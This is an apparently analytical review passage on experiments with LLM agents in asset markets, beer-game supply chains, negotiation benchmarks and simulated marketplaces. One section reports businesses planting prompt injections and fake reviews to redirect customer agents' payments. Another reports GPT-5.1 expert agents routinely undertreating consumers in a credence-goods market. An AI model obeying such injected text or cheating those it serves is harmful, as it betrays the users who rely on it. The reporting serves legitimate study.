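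Forecasting further ahead makes trends accelerate. Suppose the price has just risen by 10 percent to 200. If everyone expects it to rise another 10 percent in each of the next two periods, they forecast 242, and the formula gives a price of 233, a rise of almost 17 percent. If they then expect 17 percent growth, the next rise is about 31 percent. The experimenter rejects forecasts above 1,000, but participants learn of this limit only when they reach it.

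Saxena and colleagues count a bubble when the asset's price stays above 300, five times its fundamental value, for at least three periods. The table shows some of their markets, each with six people or six copies of one model.

| Forecasters | Runs with a bubble | Average price | Periods from start to peak | Periods to fall by half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 6 of 6 | 430 | 7.5 | 13.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 20 of 20 | 255 | 6.6 | 8.6 |
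| People | 5 of 6 | 204 | 15.6 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 6 of 15 | 187 | 12.7 | 12.3 |
| o3 | 6 of 6 | 145 | 8.2 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0 of 6 | 76 | – | – |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0 of 6 | 61 | – | – |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0 of 6 | 60 | – | – |

Of the 15 models, five produced bubbles and three kept prices at or very near 60. The other seven avoided bubbles, but most of their agents made systematically biased forecasts. Saxena and colleagues consider Qwen3-14B closer to people than standard theory is, which is true of the size and frequency of its bubbles but not their shape. Human bubbles grew slowly and collapsed quickly, while Qwen3-14B's grew quickly and took longer to deflate.

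A bubble can occur even when forecasters make no mistakes. If the part of the price above 60 grows by exactly 5 percent per period, the gain makes up for the low dividend, and forecasts of further growth come true. Most of the models' bubbles grew faster than that, as did most human ones. o3's bubbles were the exception, growing significantly faster in only one of six runs.

Saxena and colleagues then combined six different models: two that always produced bubbles on their own, two that stayed near 60, and two that did neither. Bubbles formed in 52 percent of 50 runs, and in 12 percent of runs the turbulence came only after a fairly calm first half. The two steady models must have raised their forecasts too, because the price went well above 650, which it could not have done if they had kept forecasting 60.

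Most single-model markets had the same outcome every time, so testing each model separately would not have revealed this unpredictability. But the researchers tried only one mixture, which included two bubble-prone models. A market with two Qwen3-14B agents and four copies of GPT-5 Mini would help show whether variety matters or two trend-followers are enough to make outcomes unpredictable.

### Do stronger models trade less like people?

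Struski and colleagues' smallest model produced the most human-like double auction, and they cite a 2025 paper by Wang, Xu and Zhang for the claim that larger models trade less like people. Some of the evidence fits this claim. The models that stayed at 60 in Saxena's markets were among the most capable, and in Ouyang and Sui's markets the error fell from 114 with Llama 3.1 70B to 0.05 with the newer Llama 3.3 70B. But those two models are the same size, so the improvement must come from training. Claude's error instead rose from 18.5 with 3.5 Sonnet to 27.3 with 3.7 Sonnet.

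The weakest models in the forecasting markets didn't behave like people either. Saxena and colleagues scored each model on tests of mathematics, science and coding, and found bubbles mainly in the middle of the range. Weak models extended trends too weakly to start a bubble, models in the middle fitted accelerating curves, and the strongest calculated the asset's fundamental value, 3/0.05. A comparison within one model, Qwen3-14B, supports this. It produced a bubble in all 20 runs with reasoning switched on and in none of 40 with it switched off. When the researchers left reasoning off but told the model to consider accelerating trends, bubbles formed in 52 percent of runs.

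Greater ability can therefore make a model's behavior more or less human-like, depending on where it starts. The claim holds best for the strongest models in markets where all the traders are copies of the same model.

### When no bubble forms

Agents may keep the price steady because they understand the asset or because they recognise a famous experiment. o3, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini-3-Flash could name the original study when Saxena and colleagues showed them the instructions. Recognition doesn't explain the results well, because o3 produced a bubble in every run even though it recognised the study, while Gemini-2.5-Flash couldn't name the study and its price stayed at 60. A model that copied the published human results would also have produced bubbles. But Gemini-3-Flash sometimes cited the price formula, which was not in its prompt, so it was using more than the information given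 to the human participants.

Identical copies are a more serious problem in markets with trading. People trade shares when they disagree about the price, and Ouyang and Sui found that trading increased when their agents' forecasts were further apart. Twenty copies with the same cash, shares and opinion have little reason to trade. If no orders match, the program reports the midpoint between the highest bid and the lowest ask as the market price, so the price can look stable even when nothing is sold. This may have happened with DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 70B. Their prices were almost exactly 14, and the agents' portfolios were all worth the same amount. If the agents had held different numbers of shares, random dividends would have made those values differ.

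In forecasting markets, by contrast, copies of the same model that agree with each other can inflate a bubble together, as six Qwen3-14B agents did. Agents that keep forecasting the fundamental value of 60 show that they have found it, but 60 is a good forecast only if the others make it too. If five forecasters keep forecasting 400 and the sixth forecasts 60, the price is about 330 and the sixth earns nothing.

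Varying the other traders in the market is a better test of an agent's competence. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) replaced traders who bought and sold at random with LLM traders. Prices followed fundamental value more closely as the share of LLM traders grew, and this held for all three models tested, including Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Saxena and colleagues instead placed one steady model among five Qwen3-14B agents. Both GPT-5 Mini and Gemini-3-Flash began by forecasting 60 and switched to following the trend when that failed. Gemini tried to predict the others' forecasts and earned 536 of a possible 1,300 points per period, compared with 320 for GPT-5 Mini. Although it earned more for its principal, Gemini made the market less stable. The bubbles were sharper, peaking after 6.1 periods and halving in 5.9, compared with 9.2 periods for each when GPT-5 Mini was the sixth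 forecaster.

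## Supply-chain games and unstable ordering

Like forecasts in a market with positive feedback, orders in a supply chain change what they respond to, but only after a delay. When a shop runs short of beer and orders extra, the larger order reaches the brewery weeks later, and the brewery can't tell whether customers are drinking more or the shopkeeper is worried about running out again. Researchers study how people and agents handle this problem in the beer game, which goes back to Jay Forrester's work on industrial dynamics in the late 1950s.

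### How the game works

Four firms form a line: a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Customers buy from the retailer, the retailer orders from the wholesaler, and so on up to the factory, which brews the beer. Each firm has one player, who decides once a week how many cases to order. Players can't talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what customers buy.

*Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect* (Croson and Donohue, 2006) uses a version of the beer game in which an order takes two weeks to reach the supplier and the beer takes another two weeks to arrive. Brewing takes three weeks. Every firm starts with 12 cases in stock and four cases due to arrive each week. Each week, a firm pays $0.50 for every case in stock and $1 for every case it owes its customer. The team's goal is to minimize the total cost for all four firms.

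### A rise in demand travels up the chain

In the classic game, customers buy four cases a week, then switch permanently to eight without warning. Suppose each firm orders what its customer just ordered, plus a quarter of the gap between its stock and 12 cases, and ignores beer it has ordered but not yet received. The table shows what happens if demand rises in week 1, with orders rounded to whole cases.

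| Week | Customers buy | Retailer orders | Wholesaler orders | Distributor orders | Factory brews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 8 | 10 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 8 | 12 | 13 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 8 | 11 | 19 | 17 | 4 |
| 8 | 8 | 13 | 18 | 30 | 22 |
| 10 | 8 | 12 | 25 | 33 | 44 |

In week 1 the retailer sells eight cases and receives four, so its stock falls to eight and it orders nine. In week 2 its stock falls to four and it orders ten. The wholesaler first sees the change in week 3, when the order for nine arrives. By week 5 the wholesaler has run out, so the retailer's deliveries fall short and it orders even more. In week 10 the factory starts brewing 44 cases, although customers are buying only eight a week. The distributor owes 47 cases by then, but it has 126 on order. When that beer arrives, stock will pile up and orders will collapse.

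Some of this growth is sensible. With a four-week delay, a retailer that sells eight cases a week needs 32 on the way instead of 16, so even a perfectly informed retailer would order 16 extra cases once. The rule in the example fails because it orders again every week to fill a shortage that earlier orders already cover.

The bullwhip effect is the growth of swings in orders from the retailer to the factory. The bullwhip ratio is the variance of a firm's orders over time divided by the variance of customer purchases. A ratio above 1 means that the firm's orders vary more than customer demand, and under the bullwhip effect this ratio rises from the retailer to the factory. Some researchers instead divide by the variance of orders from the next firm toward the customer, which measures one link of the chain at a time.

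### Why people order too much

Sterman (1987), in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, compares players to a diner who orders dinner whenever he is hungry and forgets what he has already ordered. He orders again each time the waiter passes, and stops only when the first meal arrives. Sterman fitted an ordering rule to the decisions of people who played the beer game. With his average estimates, the rule is roughly:

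order = expected demand + 0.26 × (17 − stock − 0.34 × beer on order)

Each week, the players ordered enough to close about a quarter of the gap between their actual and desired stock, but they counted only about a third of the beer they had ordered but not yet received. Most also blamed outside events for swings they had caused themselves.

*How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (Joo, Cheon and Lee, 2026) ran this rule as a script in a supply chain with random demand. The bullwhip ratio rose from 0.75 at the retailer to 3.76 at the factory. With a script that counted all the beer on order, the ratio stayed between 1.06 and 1.19.

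Sterman's players didn't know that demand would change only once, so part of their overreaction was reasonable. Croson and Donohue removed this uncertainty by writing the demand distribution on a board for everyone to see. Customers bought between zero and eight cases each week, with every number equally likely. A player who knows this has no reason to change the target stock, so the best policy is to order whatever the customer has just ordered. Orders then vary no more than demand. Eleven teams of four business students played for 48 weeks and could earn up to $25 each. Their orders still became more variable further up the chain, and they still neglected beer they had ordered but not yet received. Five teams of logistics professionals produced similar results in a less formal session.

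In a second experiment, Croson and Donohue let all players see the stock and backlog of every firm. The bullwhip effect shrank but did not disappear. Orders became steadier mainly at the upstream firms, and players still neglected beer on order. The information seems to have helped distributors and factories prepare for large orders without correcting the neglect that causes them. In *Replication Report for "Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect"*, Katok, Hyndman and colleagues (2023) repeated this comparison at two universities. Order variance fell at both, but the fall was statistically significant at only one.

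### Thirty runs of the same game

Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues put copies of one language model in charge of all four firms in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (May 2026). Each agent saw its own stock, backlog, incoming order, last order and last delivery, and replied with an order quantity. Demand followed the classic pattern of four cases and then eight. They ran each set-up 30 times and compared the costs with those of more than 100 Georgia Tech students, who had played in teams.

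Their best configuration was a small Qwen model with a spending limit and access to customer demand. It cost an average of 652 over 20 weeks, 80 percent less than the students' average of 3,207. (The main text names the model as Qwen-3 4B, but the appendix lists the same results under Qwen2.5 3B Instruct.)

A few student teams did very badly, so comparing the AI agents with the students' average makes the agents look better. The 11 costs in that average range from 696 to 8,785, even after Long and colleagues excluded a team with a cost of 208,920. Measured against the median of 1,735, the saving is 62 percent. GPT-5 mini without help averaged 2,142, a third below the students' mean but above their median, so a typical team beat it. The best team also did slightly better than the Qwen model without help, which averaged 728.

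Long and colleagues did not report a scripted baseline, but even a very crude script would probably have beaten the Qwen model. Suppose each firm starts with 12 cases, as in the classic game, and a script orders exactly what its customer has just ordered. With the delays stated in the agents' prompt (one week for an order and two for a shipment) and three weeks for brewing, this costs about 160 over 25 weeks. If orders take two weeks as well, it costs about 530. The Qwen model's costs averaged 1,585 over the same period. The script does well because 12 cases happen to be about enough to absorb the rise in demand, and it could never rebuild its stock after a shock. Still, the comparison suggests that the classic demand pattern is easy for a player who doesn't overreact. The prompt also names the Beer Distribution Game, so a model could recognise it and recall the standard advice.

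Long and colleagues' more important result is about the differences between runs. The table gives the costs of 25-week games played without extra help. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the average.

| Model | Average cost | Highest cost in 30 runs | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
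| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |

### How a cheap chain can be unstable

Even the worst Qwen run cost less than the average run of either of the other two models. But the upstream Qwen agents' orders varied widely from run to run, and some were extreme.

An average cost can hide an occasional very expensive run. Nine runs that cost 1,000 and one that costs 6,000 average 1,500, which looks better than ten runs at 1,600. The beer game also charges only for stock and backlog, so a chain can score well with orders that a real factory would not want to fill. Suppose a firm sells eight cases a week but receives 16 every second week. It holds eight extra cases in alternate weeks, which costs it an average of only $2 a week. Its supplier, however, gets an order for 16 cases one week and none the next, and a factory would have to pay for overtime and then for idle workers.

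### Agent bullwhip

The ordinary bullwhip ratio compares the weeks of one run. Long and colleagues also compare the same week across runs. If q is the order that firm k places in week t of run r, the run-to-run variance is:

σ²(k, t) = variance of q(k, t, r) over all runs r

They call it "agent bullwhip" when this variance increases from one firm to the next up the chain in the same week, or over time for the same firm. Since customers buy the same amounts in every run, a script without randomness would have zero variance for every firm in every week.

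With Qwen-3 4B, orders varied more between runs at firms further up the supply chain. In week 15, for example, the retailer's orders barely differed between runs, while the distributor's and factory's differed a great deal. The variation at the upstream firms also grew over time. The same pattern appeared when customers bought four cases every week, so the agents' orders could become unstable without a change in demand.

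When demand differs between runs too, the total variance of a firm's orders splits into two parts:

Var(q) = Var(average q for each demand path) + average of Var(q within each demand path)

An agent's orders vary partly because demand varies and partly because the agent can order different amounts under the same demand. Long and colleagues call growth in the first part of this variance "demand bullwhip" and growth in the second "decision bullwhip". Suppose two demand paths are equally likely. An agent orders either 6 or 10 cases on one path and either 10 or 18 on the other, again with equal chances. The average orders on the two paths are 8 and 14, which have a variance of 9. The variances within the paths are 4 and 16, which average 10. The total variance is 19, and more than half of it comes from the agent rather than its customers. Better information about demand mainly reduces the first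 part.

A simple model explains why the second part grows. Suppose each firm keeps its stock plus beer on order, minus backlog, at a target of θ weeks of forecast demand, but sets the target with a small random error each week. If the error is +3 this week, the firm orders three cases too many. Next week that error is gone, so the firm has three cases more than it wants and orders three fewer. Each error therefore disturbs two orders, and errors with variance σ² produce orders with variance 2σ². The next firm can't distinguish these disturbances from real demand. It updates its forecast, changes its own target and passes on larger swings. If λ is the weight that a forecast gives to the latest order, each further firm multiplies the variance by at least:

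Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ² / (2 − λ)

With θ = 3 and λ = 0.2, Γ is 2.6. If customers always buy the same amount and every firm's errors have a variance of 1, the variance of orders is 2 at the retailer and at least 7.2 at the wholesaler, 20.7 at the distributor and 55.9 at the factory. If firms hardly update their forecasts, these variances are about 2, 4, 6 and 8, because each firm still adds its own errors to those it receives. The variance at a given firm can't fall over time, since new errors arrive while the effects of old ones are still moving through the chain.

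The model allows negative orders, and Long and colleagues don't claim that language models follow its formula. But the model does separate the agent's contribution from that of the setting. The randomness comes from the agent, and the delays and the line of firms amplify it.

### Why voting failed

A common remedy for erratic answers is to ask a model the same question several times and use the most frequent answer. Long and colleagues tried this with 10 and with 100 answers per order, but the runs still differed widely. Taking the median didn't help either. They conclude that the model lacks a sound ordering policy, so more answers just repeat the same faulty reasoning.

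That can't be the whole explanation, because a model that made the same mistake every time would produce 30 expensive but identical runs. Some randomness must have remained after the vote. If 51 percent of a model's answers are "8" and 49 percent are "20", a vote among 100 answers will often choose 20, so two runs can order different amounts and continue from different stock levels. The supply chain then amplifies the difference. Voting would have to remove almost all randomness at every firm in every week to keep the runs similar.

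### Spending limits and shared demand

Other changes worked better. The table shows average costs over 20 weeks; the students' median was 1,735. The last column gives results for the Qwen model with two names.

| Change | GPT-4o mini | GPT-5 mini | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7,093 | 2,142 | 2,080 | 728 |
| Customer demand shared | 4,383 | 1,765 | 1,559 | 678 |
| Spending limit | 4,351 | 1,608 | 1,235 | 708 |
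| Both | – | 1,596 | 1,063 | 652 |
| Reworded goal | 3,956 | 2,620 | 1,758 | 1,236 |

The spending limit stops an agent that has run out of beer from placing a huge order. In the 25-week games, it reduced the Qwen model's average cost by 22 percent, its highest cost by 45 percent and the coefficient of variation of its costs from 26 to 12 percent. But Long and colleagues set the limit at twice the total customer demand, which a real firm would have to guess. A limit set too low would prevent agents from responding to a real rise in demand.

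More information did not always help. When agents also received five weeks of past demand and an analysis of its volatility, GPT-4o mini's cost fell to 2,171, but the newer models did worse than with current demand alone. Information about stock and beer on order helped little and often worsened the bullwhip effect.

The reworded goal was to minimise "the weighted average of backlog and holding costs" instead of total costs. Long and colleagues call its effect on the more advanced models negligible, but in their own results it raised GPT-5 mini's cost by 22 percent and the Qwen model's by 70 percent.

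### Training the agents together

Long and colleagues also trained Qwen-3 4B by reinforcement learning. The model played groups of games with random demand, and training made an order more likely if the costs after it were lower than in the group's other games. On the classic demand pattern, which was not in the training, its average cost fell from 1,585 to 952 and its highest cost from 2,847 to 1,353. The coefficient of variation halved to 13 percent. These gains did not require a spending limit, and adding one brought only a small further gain.

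Training a separate model for each firm on that firm's own costs produced a chain that cost more than the untrained one and still placed extreme orders. Long and colleagues infer that successful training requires cost information from the whole chain. However, the successful version they report also scored each order by the later costs of the firm that placed it. The difference was that it trained one shared model on the combined experience of all four firms. Pooling experience may therefore matter more than rewarding agents for the chain's total cost. Either approach would require independent firms to share data they might prefer to keep private.

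### Sharing stock levels

*Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) conflicts with Long and colleagues' finding that stock information seldom helps agents. Jiang, Hong and colleagues ran the game with random demand, with and without access to every firm's stock and backlog. They ran it 32 times in each condition, and each run lasted 20 weeks. The table gives the median variance of orders alongside the figures from the two human replications.

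| Players | Own information only | All stock and backlog visible |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.7 | 11.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12.3 | 9.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.1 | 20.7 |
| GPT-5 | 13.9 | 11.9 |
| People, University of Texas at Dallas | 20.5 | 17.6 |
| People, University of Wisconsin–Madison | 30.9 | 19.8 |

Sharing stock information made all four models' orders steadier, by amounts broadly similar to those for people. But agents that could see every firm's stock were also told to use this information "to make globally optimal decisions", while the others received no such instruction. Part of the improvement may come from this change of goal. Testing a third condition, with the instruction but not the information, would show how much.

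The medians make agents and people look more alike than they are. The average variance without sharing was between 29 and 58 for the models but over 8,000 for the students in Texas, because a few students placed enormous orders. As in the asset markets, the agents reproduced people's usual error but not the extreme cases, which cause most of the harm in a real supply chain.

Firms seldom share all their information with the whole supply chain. *LLM-based Agents in Supply Chain Games* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026), a shorter study, tested sharing between only two neighbouring firms. This significantly reduced the variance of orders with DeepSeek-V3.1, Qwen 2.5-32B and Llama 3.1-8B, whichever neighbours shared. The study describes the benefit as comparable to that of full sharing but gives no effect sizes to show how close the two were.

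### One strong agent among weaker ones

A firm that upgrades its ordering agent may raise costs for the supply chain as a whole. In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, Jiang and colleagues replaced one firm's basic model (DeepSeek-V3 or GPT-4.1) with a reasoning model (DeepSeek-R1 or GPT-5) and left the other three firms unchanged. At the wholesaler, distributor or factory, the stronger agent lowered its own firm's cost but raised the chain's total cost. At the retailer, which sees real demand, it lowered the total slightly. When all four firms had reasoning models, the total fell from 751 to 487 with DeepSeek and from 642 to 567 with GPT.

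The study attributes the harm partly to self-interest, but each agent was told to minimise its own cost, so the stronger one was better at its assigned task. The rest of the explanation is that the agents neglected beer already on order, an error people also make and one the study found in all its models. An agent that reacts more skilfully to its own shortage can still send its supplier a misleading order.

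Sharing stock information removed the problem. In the study of partial sharing, too, substituting stronger models for two Llama agents that shared information made the whole chain about as steady as an all-Qwen chain. Negotiation may also help. Joo and colleagues cite a study by Jannelli and colleagues in which agents that negotiated with each other reduced the bullwhip effect.

### Warnings that may be false

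Unlike a conventional ordering formula, an agent can read a weather warning. Joo and colleagues tested whether this ability saves money. They put a port between the factory and the next firm, an importer, and gave every firm the same typhoon warnings. On day 11, a warning put the chance of a port closure at 50 percent. On day 15, an update raised it to 70 percent or lowered it to 30. If the port closed, it closed from day 17 to day 19. Orders took four days to arrive, so after the first warning, the importer had only days 11 and 12 to place orders that would arrive before a closure.

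A three-day closure deprives the importer of about 12 units of supply. If the chance of closure is 50 percent, the expected shortage is six units, the benchmark for a proportionate reaction. The best script added half that amount, and only at the importer. When a script made all four firms stock up, the warning never lowered costs, because the retailer and wholesaler depleted the importer's stock before the port closed.

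Joo and colleagues tested four recent models, with reasoning effort set to low, on ten sequences of random demand. They reused a model's recorded answer whenever it faced exactly the same prompt, so that chance could not make runs with and without a warning differ before the warning arrived. In the table, a reaction of 1 means the model ordered as much extra as the benchmark did when the update pointed towards the port.

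| Ordering agent | Cost without typhoon closure or warning | Size of reaction | Change in expected cost due to warning | Share of goods on order counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best script | 593 | 0.50 | −8 | 100% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 618 | 0.89 | +17 | 69–90% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 686 | 1.84 | +26 | 47–80% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 852 | 3.34 | +62 | 52–84% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1,051 | 2.36 | +169 | 27% or less |

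The warning raised average costs for all four models, though the increases for the two GPT models could be due to chance. For Opus and Sonnet, costs rose on all ten demand sequences. Even when the port did close, no model gained from the warning on average. Three of the four models ordered too much, and their retailers and wholesalers also stocked up, although the port didn't supply them directly.

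Sonnet lost the most, although its reaction was not the largest. Its wholesaler emptied the importer's stock, and its importer ordered more during the closure, when nothing could arrive. Sonnet also counted the smallest share of its goods on order, the mistake Sterman found in people. Four models are too few to establish that this caused the loss. Showing each agent the sum of its stock and goods on order, minus backlog, as Joo and colleagues suggest, would test the explanation directly.

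The ordinary bullwhip effect, however, did not appear. Without a typhoon closure or a warning, all four models' orders varied less than customer demand at every firm, unlike those of the older models that Jiang and colleagues tested. The newer models may be better, or the prompts may have helped by stating the range of demand and listing the goods on order. Even with steady orders, Sonnet's chains cost 77 percent more than the script's, mainly because its agents held more stock.

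## Marketplaces where agents also search and talk

A firm in the beer game has one supplier and one customer and sends a single number each week, whereas an agent that shops for someone has to find sellers, ask what they offer, bargain and recognise a bad deal. Researchers have built marketplaces that leave some or all of this to the agents while a program sets the payoffs and carries out the transactions. Hoshino and colleagues similarly let agents negotiate over jobs in free text. The program can still calculate what each agent gained, but the more freedom agents have, the harder it is to know the best possible result.

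### Haggling over one price

The simplest case has one buyer, one seller and one product. In Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, published in May 2026, the buyer has a private maximum price and the seller a lower private minimum. The seller opens with a price above the buyer's maximum, and the two negotiate for up to ten rounds. The buyer's score is:

score = (buyer's maximum − price) / (buyer's maximum − seller's minimum)

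If the limits are $100 and $60, a price of $95 scores 0.125. The range of acceptable prices is known exactly, but the best price a buyer can get depends on the seller. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) builds nine kinds of market in a similar way, where agents can talk freely but have only five actions: buy, sell, reject, deal and quit.

In Microsoft's test, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash nearly always closed a deal but scored at or near zero. Telling GPT-5.4 to push for the best outcome raised its score by only 0.12. Microsoft also compared each step with what a scripted competent negotiator would have done. GPT-4.1 bargained carelessly and got a poor price in 95 percent of tasks. The other three bargained diligently in roughly 90 percent of tasks and still got poor prices.

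The seller was always Gemini 3 Flash, so the same model captured nearly everything as a seller and almost nothing as a buyer. Poor bargaining ability can't explain that difference, but the seller's opening price might, since GPT-5.4 agents also gave too much weight to opening offers in Smith's double auction. Letting the buyer make the first offer, or having Microsoft's script play the buyer, would show how much of the loss comes from the set-up.

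### From search to payment

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulates an entire shopping trip. Each customer has an assistant agent and each business has a service agent, with up to 100 customers and 300 invented restaurants or building contractors. Suppose a customer wants a plate of flautas at a restaurant with live music. Her assistant searches the marketplace, gets a list of names and descriptions, and messages some of the restaurants to ask about menus and amenities. A restaurant can reply with text or with an order proposal, which lists items, quantities and prices. The assistant buys by paying for a particular proposal. Agents can word their messages as they like, but only these actions have any effect.

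The customer's utility from a purchase is:

utility = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the purchase includes every requested item and amenity, and 0 otherwise. The value is twice the average price of the requested items. For example, if a customer wants flautas and live music, and flautas cost $11 on average, the value is $22. Paying $12 at a restaurant with live music gives a utility of $10, while paying $9 at one without it gives −$9. Consumer welfare is the sum of these utilities. The optimum is also easy to compute, because the cheapest business that meets each request is already known.

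When the search tool returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the optimum. With an ordinary text search, where the assistants wrote their own queries, all the proprietary models did worse than that. They still beat a script that picked the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes but ignored amenities.

The best purchase is known, but how much a mistake lowers the welfare score depends on the value the designers assign to a correct purchase. Suppose every price is $10, a wrong purchase is worth nothing, and an agent buys the right thing 80 percent of the time. It achieves 60 percent of the maximum welfare if a correct purchase is worth $20, and 70 percent if it is worth $30. The score also leaves out what the businesses earn, so a price cut counts as a gain even though it only moves money from businesses to customers.

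### More options and earlier offers

Bansal and colleagues then raised the number of search results from 3 to 100. Consumer welfare in the larger restaurant market fell by 4 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) and 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. The extra results can't have made the best available purchase worse, since an assistant could have ignored everything after the third result and kept its earlier score.

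In a talk on *Magentic Marketplace*, Gagan Bansal blames the drop on assistants that contacted too few businesses. That can't fully explain it, because welfare also fell with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which contacted every business on its list. The paper suggests that contacting more unsuitable businesses fills the assistant's context with irrelevant text and makes the first offers more likely to be bad.

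Assistants tended to accept early offers. When three businesses made proposals, every model chose the first one at least 60 percent of the time, and in some conditions GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always did. The models rarely chose the third proposal. By contrast, the order of the search results made little difference to the strongest models.

Bansal and colleagues conclude that response speed has a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality. But the businesses in the search-order test were identical, and those in the proposal test apparently were too. If so, the customer lost nothing by taking the first offer. A stricter test would make the third offer cheaper and check whether the assistant waits for it.

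### Attempts at manipulation

Some businesses added false claims to their descriptions, such as invented awards, fake reviews or warnings about food poisoning at rival restaurants. Others used prompt injection, which is text disguised as an instruction to customer agents, such as a command to always choose a particular restaurant.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by the manipulation tactics. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of them, though a strong prompt injection sometimes worked on Gemini. With GPT-4o and two small open models, prompt injections often redirected all payments to the manipulator, and fake awards and reviews also attracted business.

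In this test, even a genuine award should not affect the agent's choice, because the utility formula counts only items, amenities and price. In a real market, awards and reviews can be evidence of quality, so an agent that does well in this test by ignoring them might choose worse restaurants.

### Experts who can cheat

Car owners often can't tell whether a repair was necessary. Economists call such services credence goods. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) tested a market for them with GPT-5.1 agents. The agents don't talk to each other, so consumers have to judge experts by their prices and past results.

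Four experts compete for four consumers, each of whom has a big or a small problem with equal probability and doesn't know which. A large treatment costs the expert $6 and solves either problem, while a small one costs $2 and solves only the small problem. A solved problem is worth $10 to the consumer, and a consumer who stays away gets $1.60. An expert can give too little treatment, give too much, or charge for the large treatment after giving the small one.

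The optimum can be calculated exactly. The right treatment creates $8 for a small problem and $4 for a big one, an average of $6, so four consumers can generate at most $24 per round. If experts always give the small treatment, the total falls to $12, and theory predicts this outcome for selfish experts without rules. Theory also predicts that verifiability, a rule that experts must charge for the treatment they gave, restores the full $24. Experts would charge $3 for the small treatment and $7 for the big one, earning $1 on either, so they would have no reason to cheat.

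When agents met only once and there were no rules, consumers stayed away unless experts were told to maximise the joint payoff. Over 16 rounds, prices fell and most consumers took part, but cheating continued. Experts told to maximise their own payoff undertreated nearly every big problem, and those given no goal undertreated at least 87 percent. Experts told to care about fairness undertreated less than 5 percent. In an earlier experiment with people, experts undertreated between 36 and 73 percent, depending on the rules.

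The table shows the gain over staying away, as a percentage of the largest possible gain. "Reputation" means that consumers could recognise experts from earlier rounds.

| Experts | No rules | Reputation | Verifiability | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 13 | 14 | 34 | 46 |
| GPT-5.1, own payoff | 50 | 19 | 20 | 35 |
| GPT-5.1, no stated goal | 47 | 78 | 9 | 50 |
| GPT-5.1, fairness | 89 | 85 | 75 | 83 |

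The levels for people and agents aren't comparable, because human experts also earned $1.60 if they stayed out. The main result is the change along each row. Verifiability clearly helped people, while its effect on agents varied and was often negative. Erlei and Meub conclude that institutions have less predictable effects on agents than on people.

However, much of this variation seems to be luck. If an expert gives everyone the small treatment, each visit creates 10q − 2 dollars on average, where q is the share of visitors with a small problem. The reported incomes imply that for the payoff-maximising experts, q was about 69 percent without rules, 47 with reputation, 45 with verifiability and 51 with both. It should have been close to 50 percent each time. If it had been, with the same participation, the second row would be roughly 21, 25, 30 and 32, rising in the same order as for people.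 For experts without a stated goal, q was about 40 percent where efficiency was lowest and 73 percent where it was highest. The evidence that institutions work differently for agents is therefore weak. The evidence of persistent cheating is much stronger, because it doesn't depend on which problems consumers happened to have.

In Erlei's earlier *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025), no LLM consumer approached an expert under verifiability, but in the newer one-round markets all LLM consumers did when experts had no stated goal.

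### Traders who can break a deal

Another risk is that a trading partner takes the goods and delivers nothing. Ng and Shen (2026) studied this in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, using 18 DeepSeek-V3 agents over 200 rounds. Each agent could make only one of three goods. Making a unit lowered its payoff by 1, and consuming a unit of either other good raised it by 3. Agents bartered with their neighbours and could send private or public messages, but an agent could accept a trade and then keep its own goods. The researchers added a total of 16 scripted saboteurs that always cheated, in groups after rounds 50, 100 and 150.

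They tested messaging alone and with seven different sets of additional rules. The table shows the average utility per honest agent.

| Rules added to messaging | Rounds 1–50 | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Mediation: a program completes the trade if both sides delegate it | 359 | 1,556 |
| Rewiring: agents can drop and add trading partners | 339 | 1,352 |
| Governance: a program fines and suspends offenders | 318 | 1,288 |
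| None | 318 | 1,209 |
| Contracts with a penalty for breach | 271 | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 283 | 1,105 |
| Courts: agents pay a fee to file complaints | 206 | 852 |
| Sanctions: agents pay to punish others | 189 | 685 |

Mediation is free and makes cheating impossible when both sides use it. Contracts took several steps, and agents broke 21 percent of those due for delivery. Ng and Shen conclude that preventing cheating works better than punishing it.

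But the researchers ran each set of rules only once. When they later replaced the scripted saboteurs with LLM agents told to sabotage the market, the first version of these agents raised honest agents' utility under mediation by 14 percent. The researchers suggest that these saboteurs gave honest agents more chances to trade. If the increase was due to chance, mediation's 15 percent lead over rewiring could be too. The most damaging saboteurs, which spread hard-to-check rumours about real trades and made tempting false offers, lowered utility by 13 percent.

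Ng and Shen's explanation for the poor result with sanctions is also incomplete. They say agents left others to pay for punishment. But if nobody had punished anyone, the market should have done about as well as with messaging alone, and it did much worse even before the saboteurs arrived. Agents may have punished too much, which would hurt the market because each unit spent on punishment destroys three more.

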